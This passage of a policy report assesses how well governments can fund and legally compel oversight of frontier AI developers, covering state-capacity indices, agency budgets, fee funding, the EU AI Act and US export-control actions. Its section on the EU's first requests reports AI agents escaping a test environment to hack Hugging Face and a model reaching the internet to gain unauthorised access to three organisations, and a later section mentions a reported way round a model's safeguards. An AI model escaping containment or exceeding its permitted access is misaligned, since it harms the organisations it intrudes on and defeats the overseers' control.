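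The individual components don't help compare the leading AI states either, because rich countries have already reached the maximum score on many of them. Hanson and Sigman describe an expert rating of fiscal capacity whose top category is for states funded mainly by taxes on transactions, incomes, profits and capital. Another component is the share of its territory that a government controls. A third, the World Bank's measure of statistical capacity, covers things like whether a country has a recent population census and reports child malnutrition on time. No component covers the state's access to information inside private companies. The series also ends in 2015, before any government had a body for testing frontier models.

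### Why agreement between indices can mislead

The available indices agree on average, which might lead an assessor to use whichever is easiest to obtain. Seven commonly used measures of state capacity include the World Bank's Government Effectiveness, an early version of Capacity, a corruption index, two indices of state fragility and an expert rating of how impartially officials apply the law. Between 2005 and 2009, the correlations between pairs of these measures ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. In a principal component analysis, a technique for finding the fewest patterns that can account for a set of measures, a single pattern accounts for about 87% of the variation among the seven.

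Yet replacing one measure with another can overturn a finding. In 2008, Hanna Bäck and Axel Hadenius reported a curved relationship between democracy and state capacity. Among the least democratic countries, more democracy went with lower capacity, while among more democratic ones it went with higher capacity. Repeating the analysis with an index built from almost the same data as theirs gives a similar curve, but using Capacity gives no significant curve. With the rating of impartial administration, the curve is inverted, so that more democracy goes with higher capacity among the least democratic countries and the link weakens as countries become more democratic.

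A later analysis by Giovanni Carbone and Vincenzo Memoli also found a curved relationship between democracy and state capacity, but the result is similarly sensitive to the choice of measure. Only two of the seven measures reproduce the curve strongly, and both are indices of state fragility. Measures can correlate highly and still produce such reversals because they disagree mainly about particular countries, and a few dozen of those can be enough to change the shape of the relationship.

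Belarus is the clearest case of the indices disagreeing. On a common scale from 0 to 1, its scores for 2009 were 0.84 on the State Fragility Index, 0.68 on Capacity, 0.24 on Government Effectiveness and 0.13 for impartial administration. The Belarusian state kept firm control of its society, but its officials had little independence and did not treat people impartially. Both the high and the low scores are defensible, and which are relevant depends on whether a task requires control or fair and independent judgement. AI oversight requires a good deal of such judgement.

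The indices disagree most about states in the middle of the scale and least about those at the extremes. They agree almost completely on Somalia at the bottom and on Denmark, France and Australia at the top. Most states that host frontier developers are near the top, so the choice of index will seldom change their results. But an index that puts all of them in the same small group cannot distinguish between their AI overseers. China is the important exception among the host states because it is closer to the middle on several indices. A comparison between China and the United States could depend heavily on whether the chosen index gives more weight to order or to impartial administration.

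### The OECD's ratings of how governments make rules

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes scores that relate more closely to the activity of regulating. Its Indicators of Regulatory Policy and Governance cover how governments consult the people a proposed rule would affect, assess its likely impact in advance, and evaluate rules already in force. A country can earn up to four points for each of these three procedures, one each for its methods, how systematically it uses them, how open it is about them, and how it checks their quality.

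The OECD gets this information from a detailed questionnaire that governments answer and its staff review. The scores are therefore less sensitive than the World Bank's to the mood of business managers. But they depend on what governments report about themselves, and a ministry may carry out an impact assessment as a formality after the minister has decided.

For AI, the indicators are most relevant to revising the rules. Officials who regularly consult engineers and review old regulations are more likely to notice that a computing threshold no longer covers the models that matter. But a government could still get full marks even if nobody in it could test a model or win a case against a developer. Consulting widely before every change also takes time, and the scoring doesn't account for this, so a country may score well yet update its AI rules too slowly.

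The indicators' gaps are a particular problem for assessing the United States. The OECD does not score how American federal laws are made, because Congress rather than the executive initiates them, so the American results cover only the regulations that agencies write. They also exclude California's reporting law and the federal evaluator's voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union has its own scores, a rare advantage because most state-capacity measures fit it badly. But those scores describe how the Commission prepares laws in general, not how the AI Office supervises companies.

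A separate set of OECD indicators, on the governance of sector regulators, comes closer to what an assessor needs. It rates individual regulators in energy, electronic communications, rail, air transport and water on their independence, their accountability and the range of their powers. AI is not one of the five industries, but an assessor could use the same questionnaire for the AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. Its questions include whether a regulator can impose penalties and whether it must take instructions from a minister. The answers would describe the formal arrangements, so the assessor would still have to find out whether the regulator uses its powers.

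### AI-readiness indices

Most indices with AI in their titles measure how well a country is placed to use the technology rather than oversee it. The British consultancy Oxford Insights designed its Government AI Readiness Index to estimate how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition covered 188 countries and combined 40 indicators on government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The United States ranked first, partly because its technology sector was far ahead of any other country's.

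A measure of oversight capacity may need to count a strong technology sector as a weakness rather than a strength. If a state's power over a company depends on their relative resources, as Skocpol argued, then the wealth of American AI companies makes them harder to supervise. A large industry gives the government more experts to recruit, but it also competes for them. An index that adds the industry's strength to the government's cannot show which effect is larger. Oxford Insights also includes Regulatory Quality and Government Effectiveness among its indicators, so its index has the same problems they do.

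The International Monetary Fund (IMF) built its AI Preparedness Index for economic questions, such as which countries can expect AI to raise productivity and which have workers who can adapt. It covers 174 economies and gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Even the regulatory part mostly measures whether the law can adapt to digital business models and whether the government is effective in general. A country could score well on every part even if no one in its government had ever examined a frontier model.

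The OECD.AI Index is closer to governance, because it tracks how far countries have implemented the OECD's AI principles. Those principles include safety and accountability, but in the same recommendation the OECD also asks governments to invest in research, train workers and make data available. The overall score therefore combines promoting AI with controlling it, so two countries with the same score may have very different priorities. The parts on safety and accountability are worth reading separately, as evidence of what a government has committed to do.

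None of these indices rates a government's ability to supervise a frontier AI developer, and related data are scarce. The National Capability Benchmark was meant to score how well governments anticipate emerging change, a broader ability that AI oversight requires, but it reports finding no comparable international dataset.

### When a score helps

An index is useful when it measures something that AI oversight relies on the rest of the state to provide. For example, a regulator that fines a developer relies on ordinary courts, so a very low score for rule of law is a good reason to doubt that the fine would be enforced. Some governments use the World Bank's indicators for this kind of broad screening. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, compares each candidate country's score with the median for its income group. The World Bank recommends the indicators as a first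 look and calls them "often too coarse" for designing particular reforms.

Such a use is reasonable if the gap between the countries is larger than their margins of error, the data are recent enough to include the institutions in question, and the assessor can name the function that the score bears on. Where the underlying data are public, as the World Bank's mostly are, one relevant component is usually better evidence than the total. For judging whether a government can compel a developer to comply, for instance, the rating of regulatory enforcement is more relevant than the average that also includes tariffs and price controls.

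The same index misleads when someone uses it to rank high-scoring countries, find the limiting dimension or judge a particular agency. A quick check is to ask whether the score would change if the government doubled its evaluator's technical staff or closed the office. If it wouldn't, the score is not evidence about the evaluator. In 1995, for example, the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had a budget of about $22 million and up to 143 staff to warn legislators about the effects of new technology. The National Capability Benchmark lists the closure in a separate note because none of its indicators reflects it.

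## Assessing fiscal capacity: from tax revenue to an agency's budget

The United States had no difficulty raising taxes when Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding. An assessor therefore has to judge the state's revenue and the agency's budget separately, although most research on fiscal capacity is about revenue.

### Why researchers look at taxes

*Income taxation and the validity of state capacity indicators* (Rogers and Weller, 2014) gives two reasons why taxation became the standard proxy for state capacity. First, anyone can observe how much a state collects. Second, almost every state wants revenue, so a failure to tax is less likely to be a choice than, say, the lack of a national health service.

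Customs duties are among the easiest taxes to collect because imports pass through a limited number of ports and border posts, where a state can concentrate its officials. Income arises in millions of places, and people can hide it. High income-tax revenue is therefore much better evidence than high customs revenue that a state keeps good records, checks them and enforces payment.

Rogers and Weller calculated the share of central-government tax revenue that came from personal and corporate income taxes in 119 countries from 2006 to 2008. This share correlated at 0.48 with the World Bank's rating of government effectiveness, compared with 0.22 for the more common measure, total tax revenue as a percentage of the economy. Lesotho and Madagascar ranked among the most capable quarter of states on the common measure, while the United States, Canada and Japan ranked among the least capable. Lesotho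 ranked high largely because trade taxes supplied over 40% of its tax revenue.

The income-tax share also produces odd results. Brunei is an outlier, along with Qatar and the United States, even though it has no personal income tax. China's score is odd too. In *State capacity and the income tax*, Batson (2022) points out that China has run a broad value-added tax for more than two decades, which is hard to administer. The tax supplies 30.2% of China's tax revenue, compared with an OECD average of 20.3%. A ranking by value-added tax would put the United States last, because it has chosen not to have one.

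### Besley and Persson's model

Tax figures show what a state can do now, but not why some states built that ability and others did not. Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* treats fiscal and legal capacity as investments that a government makes before it knows how much it will need them.

Their model has two periods and two groups of citizens, one of which governs in each period. Some people have projects that earn a high return, r(H), while the rest can earn only a low return, r(L). Those with good projects borrow from the others and offer their wealth as collateral. The government sets a tax rate, t, and a level of property protection, p, but past investment limits both:

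t ≤ τ and p ≤ π

Here τ is fiscal capacity, the highest tax rate a government can sustain. Anyone can move into an untaxed informal economy and keep a share 1 − τ of their income, so a tax rate above τ would drive everyone out of the tax system. The level of protection, p, is the share of collateral that a lender can expect to recover if a borrower defaults. Legal capacity, π, is the highest p that the courts and property registers can provide.

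Average income depends on how well the courts work:

Y = [σ(1 + p)(r(H) − r(L)) + r(L)] × w

where w is wealth per person and σ is the share of people with good projects. All wealth earns at least the low return. Good projects earn an extra r(H) − r(L), both on their owners' wealth and on whatever the owners can borrow, and they can borrow more when lenders trust the courts.

In the first period the government must pay for any new capacity out of taxes:

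tax revenue = G + L(π₂ − π₁) + F(τ₂ − τ₁)

G is spending on public goods such as defence, and L and F are the costs of raising the legal and fiscal ceilings for the second period. The first small improvement costs almost nothing, but each further one costs more than the last. The second period is the final one, so there is no reason to invest in it and both costs are zero.

Governments in the model always protect property as well as they can, since this creates more income to tax. How they tax and spend depends on how valuable public goods are at the time. In a war, the ruling group taxes everyone up to the ceiling and spends the money on defence. When public goods are worth little, it taxes the other group and gives the proceeds to its own members.

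A government that invests in both capacities continues until the benefit of a little more equals the cost:

(v + m × τ₂) × D = c × L′

m × Y₂ = c × F′

- D is the extra national income from a small rise in legal capacity, and Y₂ is national income in the second period.
- v is the value that the ruling group puts on extra private income.
- m is the value it expects to get from extra tax revenue in the second period, after allowing for what its own members will pay.
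- c is the value of public money today, and L′ and F′ are the costs of the next small improvement in each capacity.

The first equation compares the cost of better courts with the income they create and the tax on that income. The second compares the cost of a better tax office with the revenue from a higher tax ceiling. That revenue is greater in a richer economy.

The two investments reinforce each other as long as m is positive. Suppose that wealth per person is 100, the low return is 1, the high return is 1.5 and a fifth of people have good projects. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases average income from 115 to 118. A state that can tax at 20% gains 0.6 in revenue per person, while one that can tax at 40% gains 1.2, so the second has twice the fiscal reason to improve its courts. Better courts also make the tax office a better investment, because there is more income to tax.

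War can affect both m and c. Expecting a war, or any other need that both groups share, raises m because tax revenue will be more valuable later, so the government invests more. But a war already under way raises c, because money spent on building capacity can't go to the army. If each group fears that its rival will control the tax office and use it against them, m can become negative for both, and neither will build one.

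Besley and Persson's evidence on war and state capacity is suggestive at best. Countries that spent more of the years from 1816 to 1975 fighting other states later did better on all four of their measures of fiscal capacity and on three of four measures of legal capacity. The link weakens in comparisons within regions, so much of it may reflect differences between Western Europe and regions such as Africa. Besley and Persson don't claim the link is causal, and they note that the data may omit states that failed to survive.

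The model is about whole states, but its reasoning about expectations also applies to an AI overseer. Legislators who think that frontier AI could endanger everyone's constituents have a shared reason to fund an evaluator before an emergency. They have less reason if they expect the other party to use the evaluator against companies they favour. Rising costs also imply that building an agency gradually is cheaper than building one in a rush.

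The model's assumption that capacity never wears out fits AI badly. Tests designed for last year's AI systems may be of little use on this year's, so an evaluator needs steady funding just to maintain its current capacity.

### From the treasury to the agency

National tax revenue does little to distinguish the governments that matter most for frontier AI. In 2024, it ranged from 18.3% of the economy in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark and averaged 34.1%, according to the OECD (2025). Even the low end would pay for a very large AI evaluator. The United States scores higher than Britain on the income-tax measure. In 2022, personal income tax made up 45.3% of tax revenue in the United States and 28.8% in the United Kingdom, according to the Tax Foundation, an American research group.

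The United States has an economy several times larger than Britain's but gives its AI agency a much smaller budget. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That implies roughly $80 million for the UK AI Security Institute. The European AI Office is harder to compare because it is part of the European Commission and promotes AI as well as supervising it. Its total spending would overstate its resources for oversight, so an assessor should look for what it spends on supervising general-purpose models.

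The wording of an appropriation can matter as much as the amount. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement for the 2026 American budget, which directs "no less than" $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST. Of this, "up to" $10 million is for CAISI, the NIST center that evaluates AI. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed minimum, although NIST's AI work as a whole does.

The House bill to write the center into law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed.

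An agency also needs to know its budget for the coming year. In late 2026, American agencies were running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for 2027 as still unsettled. In May, the House had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $160 million (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related*, 2026). An evaluator in this position can hardly promise a specialist a three-year project or sign a long contract for computing power.

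Congress can give an agency more certainty by letting it spend money over more than one year and keep fees it collects. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) would give the International Trade Administration, which is in the same department as CAISSI, $590 million for 2027. The agency could spend $102 million of this until September 2028. The draft would also let it keep and use $12 million in fees. Similar terms for CAISSI would make even a small budget more useful.

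A budget is less useful if the agency can't spend it on what it needs. The House bill caps the number of "critical technical experts" that the center may hire, and Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap. An evaluator that can't buy its own computing power may have to accept free access from the companies it tests, and they could withdraw it.

### What $10 million buys

The number of specialists an agency can afford is its budget minus computing and other costs, divided by the full cost of one specialist, including pay, benefits, office space and support. In the table below, the share of the budget spent on specialists (60%) and the three full costs per specialist are illustrative assumptions. The four budgets are CAISI's current maximum, the House bill's figure, the approximate British budget and the amount in Obernolte's withdrawn proposal.

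| Full cost of one specialist | $10 million | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 24 | 48 | 192 | 240 |
| $500,000 | 12 | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| $1 million | 6 | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Suppose further that a thorough evaluation occupies six specialists for two months, or one working year in total. At $500,000 per evaluation, CAISSI's budget would pay for 12 a year, but only if its specialists spent no time designing new tests, investigating incidents or advising other departments. They also could not evaluate more than two models at once, which would be a serious constraint if several companies released models in the same month.

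The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Running an existing benchmark on a new model may take days, while looking for hidden dangerous behaviour could occupy a large team for months. An assessor with access to the agency should replace the assumed costs with figures from the agency's payroll and records of past evaluations.

The common comparison between such budgets and AI companies' investments is a poor guide to whether an agency can do its job. The Stargate project, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to build AI infrastructure, has an announced value of $500 billion, or 50,000 times CAISSI's annual budget. But most of that money is for data centres that will train models and serve customers, and an evaluator needs to do neither.

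Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because so few firms build frontier models, the law can keep track of their development without a massive increase in state capacity. This is good reason to expect useful oversight to cost far less than the industry spends. Company spending still matters where an oversight agency competes with developers for staff and computing. Developers' salary offers determine what the agency must pay to recruit evaluators, and their demand for chips can raise the price of the computing it needs. These prices are a better guide to the agency's budget than the industry's total investment.

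### Charging the industry

Fees could free an overseer from annual arguments about its budget. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration when they apply for approval of a new medicine, and the agency commits to target review times in return. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pays for its work with levies on the firms it regulates. If five frontier developers split an $80 million levy equally, each would pay $16 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of Stargate.

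The usual worry about fee funding is that a regulator will come to treat the companies that pay it as customers. The risk is greater for frontier AI because a drug regulator has hundreds of applicants, while an AI overseer funded equally by five companies would lose a fifth of its income if one left. A voluntary scheme would be especially exposed, since a company unhappy with a critical evaluation could stop submitting its models and paying fees.

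A fee for each evaluation gives the agency an incentive to do more evaluations and to keep developers willing to return. A compulsory annual levy, based on something like a company's spending on AI research, would be due whatever the evaluator found. Legislators could set the total in advance and collect it into a common fund. The levy would reduce the agency's dependence on politics but not end it, because legislators could also cut the total.

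Ball proposes moving much of the work, and presumably much of the cost, out of government. Private bodies would certify developers that chose to take part, giving them protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. Government would license and oversee the certifiers. Developers could choose their certifier, so a lenient one might attract the most business, and Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to compete. The state would need a smaller budget, but it would still have to pay for people who can recognise a bad certificate.

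### Does rivalry over AI build capacity as war did?

Tilly's account of war and Besley and Persson's model both suggest that an outside threat could lead a government to spend more. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, argues that competition over AI now has this effect, and that leaders who see sharper rivalry invest more in the state's ability to direct industry, mobilise resources, deliver services and gather information. Wang finds that all four countries studied (the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore) have strengthened these abilities since generative AI spread.

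The choice of cases limits what the study can prove. Wang selected countries where capacity had grown, so there is no example of intense rivalry without growth, or of growth without rivalry. Differences among the four countries still give the argument some support. The United States, which sees China as a direct challenger, gets the highest ratings, and Brazil, which has no close rival, mostly gets lower ones. But Wang rates all four countries "strong" on information, even though they face very different pressures.

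A bigger difficulty is that Wang's main American example of the state's ability to mobilise resources is Stargate, whose capital comes from companies and investors. The rulers Tilly describes built tax offices because they had no other way to pay for their armies. If private investors pay for the AI race, a government can take part in it without building comparable institutions, and it gains no money to spend on oversight.

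American budgets suggest that rivalry does build capacity, but selectively. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which tries to keep advanced chips from China, received a 25% increase to $235 million for 2026, according to ARI, an advocacy group that had campaigned for more funding. The Senate's draft budget for 2027 would raise this by 76% to $414.2 million, more than 40 times CAISSI's budget. These increases are consistent with legislators paying for whatever helps them against a rival, although widespread chip smuggling was also a reason to spend more on enforcement.

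Rivalry could still benefit oversight indirectly. Export-control officials learn where large numbers of chips go, and Wang attributes new bodies to the competition, including the French institute for AI evaluation and security, founded in 2025. An assessor should count such gains only where they support an oversight function. A subsidy for a national AI company does not support oversight, and it may give the government a reason to treat the company leniently.

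### Do richer US states make more AI law?

Differences between US states offer another way to test how much fiscal strength matters. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 AI bills from all 50 states. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions, such as high income together with a Democratic governor, that tend to go with an outcome.

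Many AI bills appeared in states with either a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or high income and a Democratic governor. Few appeared in Republican-leaning states, or in states with older populations that also had lower incomes or Republican governors. Income mattered most for bills about the governance of AI systems, since the two combinations associated with many bills of this type both included high income. But New Hampshire and Wyoming, which have high incomes and Republican governors, introduced few bills on transparency. Denford and colleagues conclude that fiscal capacity makes governance possible, but political will determines whether a state uses that capacity.

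This wording overstates what the study shows about fiscal capacity. The study measures income per person, which indicates how much a state could tax rather than how much it collects or gives to its regulators. High-income states also differ from others in many ways that could produce more AI bills, including the size of their technology industries.

The number of bills also doesn't show that a government can enforce them. The study counts introduced bills, many of which never become law, and drafting a bill costs very little. Better evidence would be funding for enforcement, such as money for California's Office of Emergency Services to hire people who can investigate the incident reports it receives.

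Even a rich state may not control enough of its budget to use its powers freely. Denford and colleagues describe a December 2025 executive order that allows the federal government to withhold infrastructure funds from states whose AI laws it considers burdensome. If a state that relies on those funds lost them, enforcing its AI law could cost far more than its investigators' salaries.

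## Assessing legal capacity: from protecting property to compelling a developer

A government can fund investigators, but a developer has to answer their questions only if the law requires it. An assessor therefore needs to judge legal capacity as well as the budget. Economists mostly use "legal capacity" to mean a state's ability to protect property, and a state can do that well while lacking the powers that oversight requires.

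Besley and Persson model legal capacity as the protection of private lenders against borrowers who default, so they expect countries with more of it to have more private lending relative to the size of their economies. They consider only the risk that other private parties will take someone's property, and assume that the government never does. They accept that a more complete theory would have to drop this assumption.

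The model does not cover the position of an AI overseer. The government is a party to the dispute rather than a referee between a lender and a borrower, and it is trying to make a rich private developer hand over documents, admit testers or stop selling its best product. High private lending is little evidence that it can do so, because banks may lend freely in a country with no law that lets officials question a developer. Low lending is also little evidence that a government lacks this power, because lenders may distrust the courts in a country whose government can shut down any company at will.

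### How strong courts help and hinder

Oversight still benefits from much of what Besley and Persson describe. A developer that expects a court to enforce a fine has a reason to comply before anyone imposes one. If a company believes the rules will stay the same until release, it can plan its safety testing before it trains a model. Companies may also be more willing to share secrets if they can sue in a reliable court when an official leaks them.

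But developers can use the same courts against the regulator, and they can usually afford more lawyers. They can also invoke trade secrecy. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington research institute CSIS compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, finds that developers must typically publish their safety protocols but may redact or summarise them to protect commercial information. Redaction or summary need not weaken oversight if officials can read the full version. An assessor should check whether the regulator can see the information that trade-secret protection keeps from the public and competitors.

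Two American rulings from 2026 show which government actions courts will accept. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused, the government declared it a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand and violated the procurement statute. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum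 that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify.

In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on a narrower measure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

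The department wanted fewer restrictions on the model, so the dispute wasn't about safety oversight, but it is useful evidence about legal power. A government has a good chance of defending its own purchasing decisions, but a much weaker chance of defending a sweeping ban on other people's dealings with a company.

An agency also has far more influence if its orders take effect during a lawsuit than if it must win in court first, even if it would win equally often either way. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict.

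### A ladder of powers

An assessor can arrange an overseer's legal powers as a ladder, from the mildest to the most drastic:

- requesting information from a developer
- inspecting a model, which includes testing it
- fining the developer
- restricting or withdrawing the model.

The assessor should ask whether each power exists, whether the government has used it and whether it has survived a court challenge. A power that exists only on paper is weak evidence of legal capacity, and a lack of fines or orders is ambiguous. A court victory is the best evidence that a power will last, but a new regulator may wait years for one.

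The table applies these questions to the European Union and the American federal government in early December 2026.

| Power | EU, under the AI Act | United States, federal |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Exists; used in October; no known court ruling | Mostly voluntary agreements |
| Inspect a model | Exists; no reported use of compulsion | Voluntary agreements |
| Fine the developer | Exists; not yet used | No fines under a frontier AI statute, but penalties for breaking export controls |
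| Restrict or withdraw a model | Exists; not yet used | Exists through export controls, though lawyers dispute this; used in June; no court ruling |

Withdrawal has a technical limit as well as legal ones. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A regulator could still order the developer to take down the official download, but existing copies would keep working. The power to restrict such a model is therefore much more useful before its release.

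### The EU starts with requests

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers if those are not enough.

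The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Whether such a fine deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks the fine is. If the same developer thought it had a one-in-four chance of receiving the maximum fine, its expected cost would be €150 million, or 0.75% of turnover. It might earn more than that by releasing a leading model a few months early. This calculation leaves out reputational damage and the possible loss of access to the European market, which could cost much more than the fine. But it suggests that the EU's financial penalties will be weak if companies think investigations are rare.

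Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to the first test of these powers. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's first requests under the Act cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

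On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. The EU has therefore found the voluntary route inadequate, used its mildest power, and may soon go further. That is respectable progress four months after the Commission gained its powers, but it is not yet evidence that the Commission can make a developer change a model.

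The greatest legal uncertainty is whether a provider's duty to assess and reduce risk covers its internal research or begins only when it releases the model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over either incident. Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

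If the sceptical lawyers are right, the EU has extensive powers over a model once it is released but very little power over it before then. This would be a serious gap because the harm in both incidents occurred before release. An assessor should therefore record the Commission's powers over models on the market separately from its powers over models still in testing, and note that the latter may not exist. That will remain in doubt until a court rules or legislators amend the Act.

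### The United States starts with withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to work with companies on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The order called for a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis on the legal website Just Security argued that the administration had no lawful alternative, because the order invoked no statute, and that the courts would immediately block any permit system that lacked a statutory basis.

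Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it had to withdraw both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters take effect immediately and don't require the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation.

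The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model is probably not a release of its technology, because users receive answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code. Under the Commerce Department's 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release, and the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

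The best counterargument is that distillation could transfer much of a model's ability without anyone seeing its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. The essay replies that the regulations already exclude a similar case. Sharing compiled software with foreigners in the United States doesn't count as a release, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that dangerous answers might themselves be controlled technology, and finds the government's framework at least plausible on its face.

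No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, asked a federal court in June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce had first exempted a list of approved organisations and their staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. Both models were back by 1 July, 19 days after the letter (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

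The episode is strong evidence that a state can compel a developer without an AI statute. The prediction that courts would immediately stop mandatory permits was too confident, partly because Commerce had a statute to cite and partly because the dispute ended before any judge ruled. An assessor who searched only for AI laws in May 2026 would have concluded that the federal government could not withdraw a model. The search should therefore also include export controls, procurement rules, consumer protection and emergency powers.

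The same applies to Europe. In January 2026, months before its enforcement powers under the AI Act began, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The investigation concerned sexually explicit images made with X's AI tool Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### The price of borrowed powers

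Under general powers, companies have little idea what they must do to avoid an order. Commerce published no threshold for how dangerous a model had to be to warrant one, and the two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable, and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the test had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Another developer could not tell from these accounts how much safety testing would be enough.

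The procedure had few checks against mistakes. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts such decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, though companies can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute. In Mann's terms, the letter was closer to despotic power than to infrastructural power, because officials could act without the routine negotiation that public consultation provides.

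A power created for another purpose may also fit the problem badly. Officials worried about what the model could do, but they used a rule about nationality. Rozenshtein points out that controls on the weights could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic away from the model whose flaws the government wanted fixed.

The letter may have influenced other companies too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat, which made cooperation voluntary in name only. This is plausible but hard to prove, because OpenAI described the arrangement as part of its continuing work with the government and might have agreed anyway. If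 fear played a part, the federal government can get companies to do more than it has the legal power to require, at least until a company refuses and wins in court.

The main argument for acting this way is speed. If officials believe that a public model can help people attack computer systems, a six-month process is too slow to be useful. Several critics accept this. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Rozenshtein also calls for a statute with meaningful standards and a defined process. These critics object mainly to the absence of rules, and much less to a government having the power to stop a release.

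State legislators, by contrast, have moved away from requiring developers to be able to shut models down. CSIS notes that this requirement was among the most controversial parts of California's SB 1047, and that newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit it. The federal government could still bring about a shutdown with one letter.

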